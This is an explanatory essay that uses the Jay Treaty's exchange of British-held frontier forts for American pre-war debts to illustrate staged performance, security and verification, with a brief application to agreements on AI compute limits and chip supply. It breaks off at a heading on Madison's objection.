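# The Jay Treaty's exchange of forts for debts as a model for staged AI agreements

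## The 1783 and 1794 treaties, and what staged performance means

John Jay, the American chief justice, and Lord Grenville, the British foreign secretary, signed the Jay Treaty between the United States and Britain on 19 November 1794. It dealt with trade, the rights of neutral ships in wartime, and several disputes left over from the Treaty of Paris of 1783, which had ended the American War of Independence. One dispute was over seven forts on the American side of the 1783 boundary where Britain still had garrisons, and another was over debts that Americans had run up before the war and British merchants could not collect. How the 1794 treaty handled the forts and the debts is relevant to how governments or companies with little trust in each other could exchange promises about artificial intelligence.

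Under the Jay Treaty, formally the *Treaty of Amity, Commerce and Navigation* (1794), Britain gave up the forts first and waited for payment afterwards. A common description, in which Britain held the forts until the Americans paid, roughly fits the decade before the treaty, when Britain kept them in breach of the 1783 peace and gave the unpaid debts as a reason. Article II of the treaty required British troops to leave by 1 June 1796 and did not make their departure depend on the debts. Article VI sent the debts to a mixed commission, a tribunal with two members from each government and a fifth chosen jointly or by lot. The commission could not require any payment until twelve months after the two governments exchanged ratifications, which they did on 28 October 1795. No award could therefore fall due until almost five months after the deadline for the forts. The commission did not sit until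 May 1797, and only a convention of 1802 settled the money, as Adamson recounts in *British Debts*.

### What the peace of 1783 required

Four of the ten articles of the *Definitive Treaty of Peace* (1783), commonly called the Treaty of Paris, matter here. Under Article 4, creditors on either side were to "meet with no lawful impediment" in recovering the full value, in sterling, of genuine debts from before the peace. Sterling mattered because the paper money that Congress and the states had issued during the war had lost much of its value, and debtors would gladly have paid in it. The article obliged the states not to obstruct creditors through their laws, but it did not oblige the United States to pay the debts itself. A creditor still had to sue and win, and could collect only if the debtor had money.

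Articles 5 and 6 concerned the Loyalists, the colonists who had sided with the crown. In Article 5, Congress promised only to "earnestly recommend" that the states return confiscated estates, so it could keep its promise even if every state ignored the recommendation. The article also barred legal obstacles to anyone pursuing a claim on confiscated land, for instance through a debt or a marriage settlement. Article 6 was firmer and prohibited further confiscations or prosecutions over a person's part in the war.

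Britain's side of the bargain was mostly in Article 7. The king was to withdraw his armies, garrisons and fleets from the United States "with all convenient speed". His departing forces were not to take enslaved people or anything else that Americans owned. The treaty gave the two governments six months to ratify it but set no date for the withdrawal. It also did not say whether Article 4 or Article 7 had to be carried out first, or make either conditional on the other.

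Both governments soon failed to meet the 1783 treaty's terms. Sir Guy Carleton, the British commander, let nearly 3,000 formerly enslaved people sail from New York to Nova Scotia in 1783, according to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Virginia and the Treaty of Paris (1783)*, and British garrisons stayed at Detroit, Niagara and five other places. Virginia closed its courts to British creditors. Between 60,000 and 80,000 Loyalists, many of them also creditors, left the country. Each government justified its own breach as a response to the other's.

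### The debts, and a Congress that could only recommend

Americans owed British creditors some £5 million when the Revolution began, and Virginia planters owed £2.3 million of it. Most of this was retail credit, Adamson writes, spread across hundreds of debtors and creditors, with many claims under £500. Merchants who had traded to Virginia, Maryland and North Carolina told the British government in a petition that they had left behind more than £3 million in debts, land and other property when they had to leave the colonies in 1777. The archive Documenting the American South prints the petition as *Extract of the Case and Memorial of the Merchants of London*.

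Thomas Jefferson was a typical debtor. He owed money to the Scottish firm that bought his tobacco, and the sum quadrupled in 1774 when he took on his father-in-law's debts. He sold land during the war to pay it down, but inflation shrank the proceeds. Monticello's *Jefferson's Debt* quotes his daughter Martha, who said they would buy only "a great coat". Even willing debtors could not always pay at once, and some creditors knew it. John Adams, the first American minister in London, described a visit from Patrick Colquhoun, the provost of Glasgow, in a letter of 6 June 1785, *To John Jay*, who was then the American secretary for foreign affairs. The Glasgow merchants would accept payment in five equal yearly instalments. They worried more that their debtors would move to Kentucky and vanish.

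Congress could make treaties but could not force the thirteen state legislatures to obey them. Under the Articles of Confederation, the constitution at the time, the central government had no executive or courts of its own. In *Vices of the Political System of the United States*, written in April 1787, James Madison noted that the states had already violated the treaties with Britain, France and Holland, and that acts of Congress, though "nominally authoritative", were "in fact recommendatory only". He argued that this was partly because every general measure burdens some states more than others, and each state exaggerates its own share. He added that distrust could prevent compliance even without selfishness. If the members of a union doubt that the others will comply, none may comply, even if all would otherwise have been willing. Staged exchanges are meant to address this distrust.

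That same month Congress wrote to the states about the British complaints. The *Letter from President of Congress Arthur St. Clair to the State Executives*, dated 13 April 1787, firmly states that a treaty binds the whole nation once Congress has ratified it, and that no state may interpret, delay or obstruct it. But Congress could only urge every state to pass a general act repealing any laws that conflicted with the peace treaty, and leave judges to decide which laws those were. A note in *Papers of John Adams, volume 19* lists seven states that passed such acts: Massachusetts, Connecticut, New Hampshire, Rhode Island, Maryland, New York and New Jersey. Virginia, with nearly half the debt, is not among them. The Constitution that took effect in 1789 made treaties the supreme law of the land and set up federal courts where creditors could bring claims, but by then the forts and the debts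 had been in dispute for years.

### Why war threatened in 1794

A newer dispute over shipping turned these tensions into a crisis. Britain and France had been at war since February 1793, and that November the British government secretly authorized its ships to seize neutral vessels trading with the French West Indies. The historian Hickey (2025), in *The Jay Treaty of 1794*, puts American losses at about 250 merchant ships, 150 of which British admiralty courts had condemned by the start of March 1794. In February 1794 Carleton, by now Lord Dorchester and governor-general of Canada, told a visiting Native delegation that he would not be surprised by war with the United States within the year. A week later he ordered a new British post, Fort Miamis, in what is now northern Ohio. The United States was already fighting a confederacy of Native nations in that region, and British agents were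 supplying the confederacy.

Neither government wanted a war. The United States lacked the strength to take the forts. Close to 90 per cent of its federal revenue came from duties on imports and shipping, and about 90 per cent of its imports came from Britain and its territories. Britain was fighting a war in Europe and did not want to lose its main trading partner. President Washington sent Jay to London, over the objections of eight senators who thought him too friendly to Britain or opposed the mission itself.

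### Staged performance

Staged payments for building a house illustrate most of the ideas needed for the rest of the subject. *Deposits and payments for building work*, from Consumer Affairs Victoria, the Australian state's consumer regulator, gives the usual schedule: the owner pays 10 per cent of the price when the base is complete, 15 per cent at the frame stage, 35 per cent at lock-up (when the outer walls, roof, doors and windows are in place), and 25 per cent at fixing (when the cupboards, baths and internal doors are in). The regulator's checklist for builders, *Taking payments for building*, gives a deposit limit of 5 per cent on all but the smallest contracts. If the owner pays the full 5 per cent deposit, 10 per cent of the price is left to pay on completion.

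*Performance* means doing what an agreement requires, as opposed to promising it. After signing a building contract, the builder performs by laying the base and the owner performs by paying for it. *Staged performance* is an exchange divided into steps, where each side's next step depends on the other's last one or on a fixed date. On a $400,000 house, an owner who paid everything in advance would risk the whole sum, and a builder who took a $20,000 deposit and the rest at the end would be owed $380,000 by then. With stages, the owner risks at most the $20,000 deposit before any work is done, and the builder's largest unpaid stage, lock-up, is worth $140,000.

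*Verification* is finding out whether the other side has performed. Here the building surveyor does this, since the guidance tells owners to check that the work has passed inspection before they pay. *Security* is something one side holds and can keep if the other fails to perform. The owner's security is the unpaid part of the price, which can go towards hiring someone else if the builder abandons the job. Britain's security was the forts. In 1794 some members of Congress proposed sequestering debts owed to British creditors to give the United States security too, but the proposals failed.

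Holding a security can also hinder the performance it is meant to secure. Adams told Colquhoun, who spoke for the creditors, that the forts kept Americans out of a valuable trade whose profits would have helped them to pay. By Adams's account, Colquhoun agreed that holding the forts was "a very foolish Thing". Adams had every reason to report the conversation that way, but the argument doesn't depend on his report, since losing income doesn't help debtors pay sooner.

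Under the definition of staged performance, a step can fall due on a fixed date or when a condition is met. Suppose the owner had to pay $60,000 on 1 June whether or not the frame was standing. The contract would still have stages, but the payment would no longer depend on the builder's work, and an owner who withheld it would be in breach. The Jay Treaty likewise tied the release of the forts to a date.

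A homeowner and a builder also have legal protections that two governments lack. In Victoria, the builder must show the client an insurance certificate before taking any money for larger jobs, and either party can go to court. Nations, as St. Clair told the states, cannot use courts "to compel performance of contracts" and are left with "an appeal to heaven and to arms". Stages reduce how much a homeowner would have to recover in a lawsuit, but governments may also have to rely on them to enforce the agreement.

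### Three ways to order an exchange

English judges were classifying promises by their order of performance well before the peace treaty of 1783. In *Kingston v. Preston* (1773), as reprinted by the law website Justia, Lord Mansfield first described independent promises, where either party can sue over a breach but neither can excuse its own breach by pointing to the other's. Articles 4 and 7 of the treaty resemble these, since nothing in them sets an order. But independent promises work because a court can award damages to either side, and here there was no such court. Madison also recorded a rival doctrine for leagues of sovereign powers, under which one party's breach of any article releases the other parties. With no court and no agreed order, each government could wait for the other and feel justified. An agreement can set the order in three ways.

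An agreement can require one side to perform first. In Mansfield's case, a tradesman had promised to hand over his business, and the buyer had promised to give security for the price. The court held that the security had to come first, because otherwise the seller would have had to part with his stock and trust a man who "was admitted to be worth nothing". This design is simple, but it puts all the risk on whoever moves first, which is why both sides in the 1780s preferred to go second. Congress passed on to the states Britain's assurances that it would perform once the Americans had. According to Encyclopedia Virginia, Virginia agreed in 1787 to open its courts but made this conditional on Britain leaving the forts and compensating the former enslavers.

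If both sides act at once, as when a shopkeeper hands over goods and takes cash, neither has to trust the other to perform later. Britain and the United States could not exchange forts for debts this way, because a garrison can march out in a day, but hundreds of creditors had to prove their claims one by one, and a debtor with a ruined plantation needed years to pay. A third party could in principle hold both halves of an exchange and release them together, but then both governments would have to trust it.

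Or the sides can alternate in small steps, as the builder and the owner do. The Glasgow merchants' five instalments would have divided only the American half of the exchange. To alternate, Britain would have had to divide its half as well, say by giving up one of the seven forts for each seventh of the £5 million, or roughly £700,000 per fort. A side that was cheated could then have stopped after losing one step's worth. But somebody has to verify every step, and not everything divides neatly, since one fort may command a strait and another very little. There is also nothing left to withhold after the last step, so alternation works only if the sides have some further reason to finish. The Jay Treaty instead exchanged forts for debts in two large steps, and Britain took the first.

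An agreement about AI would exchange different things. A government, or an AI developer (a company that trains the most capable models), might promise to keep its training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, below a limit. It might let inspectors into its data centres, supply or withhold advanced chips, or share information about what its models can do. Some of these, such as chips, are easy to divide into monthly shipments. Others, such as knowledge of how a model works, cannot be taken back once a rival has them. A promise to limit training covers future work, in buildings the other side may never have entered, so there is nothing to inspect on the day of signing. Can the order of the steps enforce performance when neither side can check the other beforehand?

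## Britain keeps the forts as security, 1783–1794

Britain kept its garrisons in the forts for eleven years after the peace. When the Americans demanded the forts, Britain answered that the United States must first honour its own promises. The forts became security for the debts because Britain already held them, not because of anything in the 1783 treaty. Holding them did not get the debts paid, and by late 1793 the British government reportedly meant to keep them whatever the Americans did.

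### What the seven forts were worth

Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, listed the forts in a letter of May 1792, printed in his *The Works, vol. 7* (1905). Michilimackinac guarded the passage between Lakes Huron and Michigan. Detroit and Niagara stood at either end of Lake Erie, Oswego on Lake Ontario and Oswegatchie on the St Lawrence. Two small posts, Pointe-au-Fer and Dutchman's Point, stood on Lake Champlain. The American list had changed since 1785, when Adams's *A Memorial to the Marquis of Carmarthen on the Frontier Posts* demanded Presque Isle and Sandusky, on Lake Erie, instead of the two posts on Lake Champlain.

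Hickey describes most of the forts as undermanned and in poor repair, but their location made them valuable. A garrison at Niagara or Detroit could control who used the lakes, and any American attack on Canada would have had to get past it. The forts also helped Britain control the fur trade, which brought in £200,000 to £250,000 a year and yielded another £40,000 to £50,000 in taxes. These figures cover the whole trade, so they overstate what Britain would have lost by leaving. Still, a year's income from furs equaled 4 or 5 per cent of the £5 million debt. The taxes went to the British government, so it earned money from the security it held while the private merchants who were owed the debts waited for theirs.

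The fur trade and the defence of Canada both depended on good relations with the Native nations who trapped and sold the furs. The Niagara-on-the-Lake Museum quotes a wartime warning from Frederick Haldimand, the governor of Quebec, that Britain must keep their friendship whatever it took, "for if they do us no good, they may do us much harm".

### No orders to leave

Carleton received orders in April 1783 to evacuate New York and finished in November. The Americans accepted the delay because he had to ship out an army, its stores and thousands of refugees. The forts were much smaller. Jefferson estimated that similar orders could have reached the most distant fort within a month, and that the Americans could have had all seven by the end of May.

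Instead, Haldimand repeatedly told the Americans that he had no orders to leave. In August 1783 Washington sent Baron von Steuben, a Prussian-born general in the American army, to Canada to arrange the handover. Haldimand told him that he had orders to stop fighting but none to evacuate. The governor of New York tried in March 1784 and also failed. In May, Congress told General Henry Knox to find out exactly when the British would go, as a letter from Mifflin, its president, records. Haldimand replied in July, in a letter catalogued as *Western forts*. Ministers had now informed him that both sides had ratified the treaty, but he still had no orders to evacuate and so could not give a date. He promised to act without delay once the orders came.

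Jefferson inferred from these answers that London had never sent an order to leave and had never intended to. He was right about the order, but he did not know that Lord Sydney, the home secretary, had written to Haldimand on 8 April 1784 to approve his refusal and tell him to put off the evacuation. George III ratified the peace treaty the next day. Haldimand's July letter mentions news of the ratification from London, so he had probably received Sydney's letter too. If so, he had instructions to stay, although it was true that he had no orders to leave.

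The debts may have been part of the reason for the original order, but most of the debt laws that Britain later complained about did not exist yet. Sydney did complain that the Americans had not yet carried out a single article of the peace treaty, and some states still had wartime laws against British creditors in force. But Sydney also wanted to give the fur traders time to bring out their property. Of the post-war debt laws that Jefferson later had to defend, only one, which Virginia passed in December 1783, was old enough for London to have heard of it. South Carolina passed the next on 26 March 1784, thirteen days before Sydney wrote, which was too late for the news to cross the Atlantic.

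Historians have disagreed about Britain's other reasons for keeping the forts. Samuel Flagg Bemis, whose *Jay's Treaty* (1923) was the standard work for most of a century, put the fur trade first. A. L. Burt, writing in 1940, thought the more urgent fear was that Native nations would attack the garrisons and traders once they learned that Britain had signed their land away. Charles Ritcheson (1969) was more sympathetic to London and took its complaints about American conduct more seriously. Hickey, drawing on Jerald Combs's 1970 study, writes that the forts were of more immediate value for influence over the Native nations and control of the fur trade. These two motives are hard to separate, because a war with the Native nations would have ruined the trade, and Britain would still have had both if Virginia had paid its debts.

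### How the states blocked the creditors

The states could keep British merchants from collecting their debts by delaying lawsuits, letting debtors hand over land or goods where the law had previously allowed imprisonment, or making creditors accept paper money. South Carolina suspended all debt suits for nine months in 1784 and then allowed creditors to collect only in four yearly instalments. Rhode Island, New Jersey and Georgia made paper money legal tender in 1786. Virginia kept its courts closed to British creditors. In June 1784 its legislature resolved to open them once Britain had compensated Virginians for the formerly enslaved people who had left with Carleton, or once Congress judged opening them indispensable.

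An abstract in The Papers of John Jay summarizes the merchants' further complaints. Several states barred them from collecting interest. In Pennsylvania, lawyers were afraid to take the merchants' cases. A Virginia law let a debtor pay the state treasury and count the debt as settled. If he owed £100 sterling, he could hand the state £100 in paper money worth a fraction of that, and the merchant in Glasgow would get nothing. After the peace it was unclear whether such payments still counted. A Maryland court decided that they did not and made a debtor named Dorsey pay again, this time to his creditor. Federal judges in Virginia were still considering the same question in 1792.

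Jefferson defended the states by arguing that the war had drained the country of coin, and that selling every acre in the United States would not have raised enough coin to pay the British at once. He said the creditors understood this, since their chairman in London had been willing to accept payment over seven years. He also argued that most of the laws applied equally to American and British creditors. The first two points are reasonable, but the third does not help him much, because Article 4 of the peace treaty ruled out legal obstacles, whether or not they also applied to Americans.

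### Each breach becomes the reason for the other

John Adams, the American minister in London, formally demanded the forts in December 1785. The Marquess of Carmarthen, the British foreign secretary, took almost three months to answer. According to *From John Adams to John Jay, 27 February 1786*, Carmarthen apologized for the delay and explained that he wanted to include all the state laws about debts in one list. The list filled most of a 24-page enclosure. So Britain assembled its case after the Americans had asked for the forts, but Carmarthen did not need to invent the grievances, because the merchants had been petitioning for years.

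Carmarthen accepted that Britain had promised to leave the forts, writing in *To John Adams from the Marquis of Carmarthen, 28 February 1786* that no doubt could arise about either the letter or the spirit of Article 7. But he thought it would be folly for one side to keep its word while the other broke its own whenever that was convenient. Britain would carry out every article as soon as America showed "a real Determination to fulfil her Part of the Treaty". A homeowner's contract names the stage at which the next payment is due, but Carmarthen did not say what would count as a real determination. It could have meant a resolution of Congress, the repeal of conflicting laws in every state, or payment to the merchants.

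In *From John Adams to John Jay, 25 May 1786*, Adams told Jay that it was useless to expect the forts, a commercial treaty or anything else until the states had repealed all these laws. The creditors had formed a society that sent committees to the prime minister, and the government feared the noise they could make. Adams considered letting states deduct what Britain owed their citizens from what their citizens owed Britain, which would have given the Americans a security of their own. He decided against it because he thought it would look bad to complain of British breaches when Britain could prove more important American ones. In a letter to a relative the next day, he summed up his policy as "Faith and Retaliation", by which he meant keeping the treaty to the letter and then hitting back as hard as possible at British restrictions on American trade.

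Congress could not follow this advice quickly. It had already asked Adams to drag out the talks so that he would not have to demand a yes or no, as Jay's letter of 1 May 1786 shows. Jay meanwhile wrote to the state governors to find out what their legislatures had done. In his report of 13 October 1786, he reviewed the British complaints and the text of the offending laws, and recommended that Adams "candidly" admit that America had violated Articles 4 and 6, just as Britain had violated Article 7. Jay was blunter in *To John Adams from John Jay, 1 November 1786*, writing that there had "not been a single Day since it took Effect" on which some state had not broken the treaty, whichever of the possible dates one chose for its taking effect.

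It was unusual for a government to produce so frank an account of its own breaches for use in a negotiation. Congress did not adopt resolutions against the obstructive state laws until March 1787, and St. Clair sent them to the states in April. Adams showed the resolutions to Carmarthen, who "appeared to be sincerely and highly pleased". Adams formally presented the states' response in London in September, but the British garrisons stayed in the forts.

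Carmarthen could say that the Americans had not fully complied, because Virginia's repeal would not take effect until Britain met its own obligations. Britain would not leave the forts until the Americans had complied. Each condition was understandable on its own, but together they let both sides wait indefinitely. An agreed date, or a rule about who went first, would have ended the deadlock.

### Jefferson and Hammond argue about who broke first

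In 1791 Britain sent George Hammond to the United States as its first minister there. That December, Jefferson sent him a formal complaint about the forts. Hammond answered in March 1792 with a long list of American laws and court decisions, and in May Jefferson replied item by item, attaching some sixty supporting documents.

Jefferson's reply rests mainly on the order of events. By 6 May 1783 Carleton had put a large number of formerly enslaved people on ships for Nova Scotia, although the treaty forbade British forces to carry them away. (Carleton answered that he had found them free and had no right to deprive them of their liberty.) By August Haldimand had refused to discuss the forts. The first post-war state law on debts that Jefferson listed came in December. He concluded that Britain had broken the treaty "in England, before it was known in America", and that Carmarthen had later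 reversed cause and effect.

Jefferson's argument is strong against the claim that Britain was only retaliating, but much weaker as proof that the states were only retaliating. He excluded every state law passed before 11 April 1783, when Congress received official word of the peace terms, on the ground that wartime acts could not breach a peace that did not yet exist. But a wartime law that stayed in force after the peace blocked creditors as effectively as a new one. Virginia's bar on lawsuits by British creditors still needed repealing in 1787 because it had never lapsed. Jay, who reviewed the same laws for his own government in 1786 and had no reason to side with Britain, found that the states had breached the treaty from the first day.

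They also disagreed about the facts. Hammond wrote that in some southern states no British creditor had recovered a debt in court. Jefferson produced letters from members of Congress, including James Monroe of Virginia, who said that the courts there were open and that creditors had collected. But Georgia's delegation could not name any recovery. According to Encyclopedia Virginia, no Virginia debt case was settled in a British creditor's favour until 1794, which appears to conflict with what Monroe wrote. Jefferson and Hammond had each relied on people with an interest in the answer, and neither could send anyone to check. In June 1793, a year after his major reply, Jefferson was still writing to Hammond about the treaty.

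### Who may withhold, and who decides

Jefferson gave Hammond the eighteenth-century rule on broken treaties. When one party breaks any article, the other may declare the whole treaty dissolved, withhold performance of "equivalent articles", or let the matter pass. The second option matters here because it allows an injured government to respond without going back to war. The word "equivalent" sets some limit on the response, but the rule includes no way to work out, for example, how many forts are equivalent to a closed courthouse in Virginia. It leaves the injured party to judge both the injury and the size of the response.

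It also assumes that a single government makes the choice for each side. Jefferson pointed out that only Congress could declare a treaty broken, and that Congress had taken care not to do so. By his account, the states therefore had no authority to withhold anything. So he defended their laws as a mercy to ruined debtors that Britain's conduct had made easier to excuse.

The modern version of this rule is Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. If one party to a two-sided treaty commits a material breach, the other may invoke it as a ground for ending the treaty or suspending all or part of it. A breach is material if it is an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or violates a provision essential to its object or purpose. This is narrower than Jefferson's rule, under which a breach of any article was enough. Both governments could still have met the test. Withdrawing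 an army is nearly the whole purpose of a peace treaty, and Britain could have replied that it would never have signed without a promise to its creditors.

The Vienna Convention adds a procedure that the 1780s lacked. Under Article 65, a state that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the other in writing and, unless the case is especially urgent, wait at least three months. If the other objects, the two must look for a peaceful solution. If they find none within a year, either can start conciliation under Article 66, but the conciliators' report is not binding. Article 65 also lets a state wait to raise the other's breach until the other demands performance, which is roughly what Carmarthen did in February 1786. The modern rules would have forced Britain to put its reasons in writing and discuss them. But unless both governments had agreed to accept a ruling from a court or an arbitrator,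 each would still have decided for itself whether it was in the right.

### A security that pays its holder

A security works best when it is worth a lot to the side that wants it back and little to the side that holds it, because the holder then has little reason to keep it once the other side has done what it promised. A king who took a rival's son hostage, for example, had little use for the boy himself. The forts were valuable to both Britain and the United States, which weakened them as a security in two ways.

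Britain had little reason to hurry, because holding the forts brought it furs, taxes and influence over the Native nations for as long as there was no settlement. The loss from the unpaid debts fell mainly on British merchants, who could put pressure on ministers but could not order the garrisons home.

The Americans also had poor grounds for trusting Britain to leave even if they did pay. Detroit would have been worth as much to Britain after the debts were settled as before. Only the risk of losing trade or provoking a war by breaking its promise could then have made Britain leave. A homeowner also gains by keeping the builder's last instalment, but the builder can sue. The United States could not sue for Detroit, so if it had kept its side of the bargain first, it would have been relying on the same good faith that Britain had refused to show.

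British demands also seem to have grown over time. The Lehrman Institute's *Jay Treaty* quotes the historian Robert Ferrell, who says Hammond's instructions tied the evacuation of the forts to the debts. They also told him to seek a neutral Native state between the Ohio and the Mississippi, which would have taken a large part of the territory Britain had conceded in 1783. The same page quotes a history by Morison, Commager and Leuchtenburg, which says that near the end of 1793 the foreign secretary, Lord Grenville, told the American minister in London that Britain would hold the forts indefinitely. He no longer pretended that payment of the debts would change this. The account is second-hand, and within a year Grenville agreed to give the forts up. But if that account is accurate, Britain had stopped treating the forts as security by late 1793, and paying the debts would not have recovered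 them.

The occupation also put no pressure on the people who could get the debts paid. A Virginia planter who owed £500 lost nothing when British troops stayed at Niagara. The occupation hurt American fur merchants, western settlers and Congress, which wanted the debts paid but had no power over the planter or the judge who protected him. In his *Letter from George Washington to John Jay* (1786), Washington admitted that American violations had given the British a "well grounded" pretext. But if Congress told the state legislatures that they had violated the treaty, he wrote, "they will laugh in your face".

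### Did the pressure help to create a stronger government?

On one reading, keeping the forts slowly worked for Britain. Congress could not make the states comply with the peace treaty, and the humiliation of the forts helped persuade Americans to build a government that could. Supporters of the Constitution argued that Britain would never give up Detroit unless Congress could tax and raise an army, and Encyclopedia Virginia counts this among the arguments that carried Virginia's narrow vote to ratify in 1788. Adams had told Congress two years earlier that it would need full power over trade to force Britain to act. Under the new Constitution, creditors could finally turn to federal courts, and payment came later.

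This is partly right, and the people involved plainly made the connection, but the forts were one grievance among many. In the letter admitting the daily violations, Jay was equally worried about an armed revolt in Massachusetts and paper money in Rhode Island. Washington's complaint covered every kind of request that Congress made of the states, including requests for money. Spain's closure of the lower Mississippi angered the west as much as anything Britain did. Americans would probably have replaced the Articles of Confederation around this time even if Haldimand had left the forts in 1783.

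Later events also count against the argument. If Britain was waiting for an American government that could keep its word, there was one from 1789. Britain then took two years to send a minister, told him to ask for a Native state as well, and kept the forts. So even if the pressure did make the United States better able to carry out its obligations, it did not lead Britain to give up the forts. Anyone who uses a security to push a weak government into reform would have to be willing to give it up once the government reforms.

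### The nations without a seat

The Indigenous peoples on whose land the forts stood had no part in these dealings. Britain and the United States disputed which of them should hold Detroit, and both assumed that one of them should. In 1783 Britain gave the United States territory that it had earlier reserved for Indigenous peoples, which The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Paris 1783* describes as a betrayal of earlier treaties and alliances. *The American Revolution in Indian Country* (Calloway, 1995) notes that the peace treaty did not mention them.

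The deadlock helped, for a time, a confederacy of Native nations north of the Ohio that the Mohawk Joseph Brant helped to lead. British officials would not formally recognize the alliance, but traders from Canada kept it supplied with guns. Its forces defeated American armies under Josiah Harmar in 1790 and Arthur St. Clair in 1791. Jefferson blamed the war on Britain's hold on the forts and thought only American possession of them would end it. Jay had been more candid about American conduct in 1786, when he told Adams that Americans had committed "several unprovoked Acts of Violence" against Native people and that the government should have punished them. That autumn an expedition from Kentucky had destroyed several Shawnee villages.

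The nations discovered the limits of British support in August 1794, when an American army under Anthony Wayne defeated their confederacy at Fallen Timbers, in northern Ohio. The survivors ran to Fort Miamis, which Dorchester had ordered built that year. Hickey relates that its commander, Major William Campbell, kept them out because he was afraid of starting a war with the United States. "I cannot let you in," he told them. Three months later, in London, Jay and Grenville signed a treaty that promised that fort and the others to the United States.

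## The 1794 timetable and the handover of the forts in 1796

The text of the Jay Treaty required Britain to leave the forts by 1 June 1796, whether or not the Americans had paid anything. But in the spring of 1796 the House of Representatives nearly refused the money needed to carry out the treaty, and American officials reported that Britain would keep the forts if the House refused.

### Settling without deciding who was to blame

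In the preamble to *The Jay Treaty*, the two governments state that they wish to end their differences "without reference to the Merits of Their respective Complaints and Pretensions". Jefferson and Hammond had argued at length over whose breach came first, and this wording let both governments drop the question without conceding it. The rest of the treaty takes the same approach. Article VI describes obstacles that British merchants "alledged", and Article VII describes complaints that American merchants had made, so neither government admits to anything.

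The question of blame partly remained. Before awarding money to a creditor, the five commissioners would have to decide whether an American law had caused the loss, which was much of what Jefferson and Hammond had disputed. But they had the power to decide and would consider one claim at a time, and the two governments could now carry out the rest of the treaty.

Article II gave Britain a little over eighteen months from the signing to withdraw its troops. In the meantime, Americans could settle anywhere up to the 1783 boundary except around the forts. Settlers and traders living near the forts could keep their property and had a year after the evacuation to declare that they would remain British subjects. Anyone who stayed and made no declaration became an American citizen.

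Article III made the forts easier for Britain to give up by letting British fur traders keep working south of the lakes after the soldiers left. British subjects, American citizens and Native people could cross the boundary and trade on either side, except in Hudson's Bay Company territory, and neither country could tax furs brought over by land or inland water.

### The two commissions

Article VI went much further than the peace of 1783 by making the United States itself liable. If legal obstacles since the peace had kept a creditor from recovering in full, and the ordinary courts could no longer provide a remedy, the United States would compensate the creditor for the loss. It would not pay for losses that would have happened anyway, or that the creditor had caused by delay or neglect. Suppose a Virginia planter owed £500 and could have paid it in 1784, when the courts were closed to British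 creditors, but had lost everything by the time they opened. The United States would owe the creditor for that loss, but would owe nothing if the planter had already been bankrupt at the peace.

The two governments appointed four commissioners, who had to choose a fifth unanimously. If they could not agree, each side proposed a name and they drew one of the two by lot. The fifth would decide every disputed claim if each side's members voted together, so both governments accepted an even chance in the draw that the other's candidate would have the deciding vote. The commission's awards were final, and the United States had to pay them in coin.

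Three commissioners could act for the board only if they included the fifth member and at least one commissioner from each side. This stopped one government's appointees from meeting without the other's, but it also let the two commissioners from either side halt all business by staying away.

A matching commission in London, under Article VII, dealt with the ships that Britain had seized since the war with France began. Britain was to pay for these seizures, without the twelve-month wait required for American payments. The commission also heard some British claims against the United States for ships captured in American waters or by vessels that had armed in American ports.

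Each side's claims had their own commission, so both governments had something to lose. If the United States stopped compensating British creditors, Britain could stop compensating American shipowners. The treaty did not link the two kinds of payment, but the temptation to link them was obvious. Britain would keep this leverage after it gave up the forts.

Article X barred both governments from ever seizing private debts, bank deposits or holdings of public funds because of a war or national dispute. The Americans thus gave up the security that some members of Congress had proposed in 1794.

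### Who was exposed, and when

No payment could fall due until twelve months after the governments exchanged ratifications. If they had done so before 1 June 1795, an award could in principle have fallen due before the British left the forts. But Washington did not submit the treaty to the Senate until 8 June 1795, and by then the timetable required the British to leave before any payment could fall due. Grenville can hardly have expected payment first anyway, since the commissioners would have had to meet, hear evidence and decide claims within about a year.

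| Date | Step | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 1794 | Jay and Grenville sign the treaty | Britain holds the forts, and its creditors are still waiting |
| 28 October 1795 | The governments exchange ratifications | The treaty binds both sides, and the twelve months before any payment begin |
| 1 June 1796 | British troops must be out of the forts | Britain has no forts and no payment |
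| 28 October 1796 | First day on which an award can fall due | The United States may have to start paying |
| 18 months after the commission is ready to work, or 24 in special cases | Last day for creditors to file claims | The full American bill is still unknown until the commission has decided them |

Until June 1796 the Americans risked little, because they had promised not to seize British debts but had not paid anyone. Britain's risk began when its garrisons left the forts, because it then had to rely on the United States to pay whatever the commission awarded. If the Americans refused, Britain could get Detroit back only by fighting for it.

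Britain was exposed for longer than the gap of almost five months between the two deadlines suggests. Even if the commission had been ready to work when the governments exchanged ratifications, creditors could have filed claims until late April 1797, almost eleven months after the forts were due to be handed over. Many creditors would have had to wait longer for a decision.

### The House claims a choice

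The president and the Senate had ratified the treaty, but only Congress as a whole could provide money to carry it out. Washington sent both houses the text with his *Special Message* of 1 March 1796, four months after the exchange of ratifications. On 24 March the House voted 62 to 37 to ask for Jay's instructions and correspondence.

In his *Message to the House Regarding Documents Relative to the Jay Treaty* of 30 March, Washington refused to hand over the papers. He argued that a treaty did not need the House's assent to be valid, and pointed out that the Constitutional Convention had rejected a proposal to make treaties depend on a law. The next day he admitted to Alexander Hamilton that he had considered whether releasing the papers might make the money easier to get. But he thought that if he released only some of them, his opponents would say he had kept back the ones that mattered.

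The House answered on 7 April, declaring by 57 votes to 35 that when a treaty depended on laws only Congress could pass, the House had a right to decide whether carrying it out was expedient. This view had some support. The record of debates in *Treaty-Making Power* quotes James Wilson, a framer of the Constitution, who had expected the House's power over legislation to have a "strong restraining influence upon both President and Senate" in making treaties. Even Vice-President Adams, who wanted the treaty carried out, accepted that the House could ask for papers and give its opinion. In *John Adams to Abigail Adams, 19 April 1796*, he added that members should still feel bound because the nation had given its word.

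The House was now claiming the right to decide whether to carry out a treaty that the president and Senate had made. For Britain, this was uncomfortably similar to the 1780s, when the states had declined to carry out a treaty that Congress had ratified. Adams told his son Charles that 29 members, more than half of the opposing majority, came from Virginia and North Carolina. British merchants had large claims in both states, and Adams listed debts first among the opposition's motives. But he was partisan, and many members disliked the treaty for other reasons.

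The House was considering money only for the expenses of carrying out the treaty. No commission had met, so none of the money could go to a creditor. Washington thought each debt commissioner would earn at least £1,000 a year. He had already nominated Thomas Fitzsimons, a Philadelphia merchant, and James Innes of Virginia to the debt commission on 31 March, and the Senate confirmed them the next day. So before it gave up the forts, Britain could at most see the Americans pay for a tribunal.

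### Madison's objection

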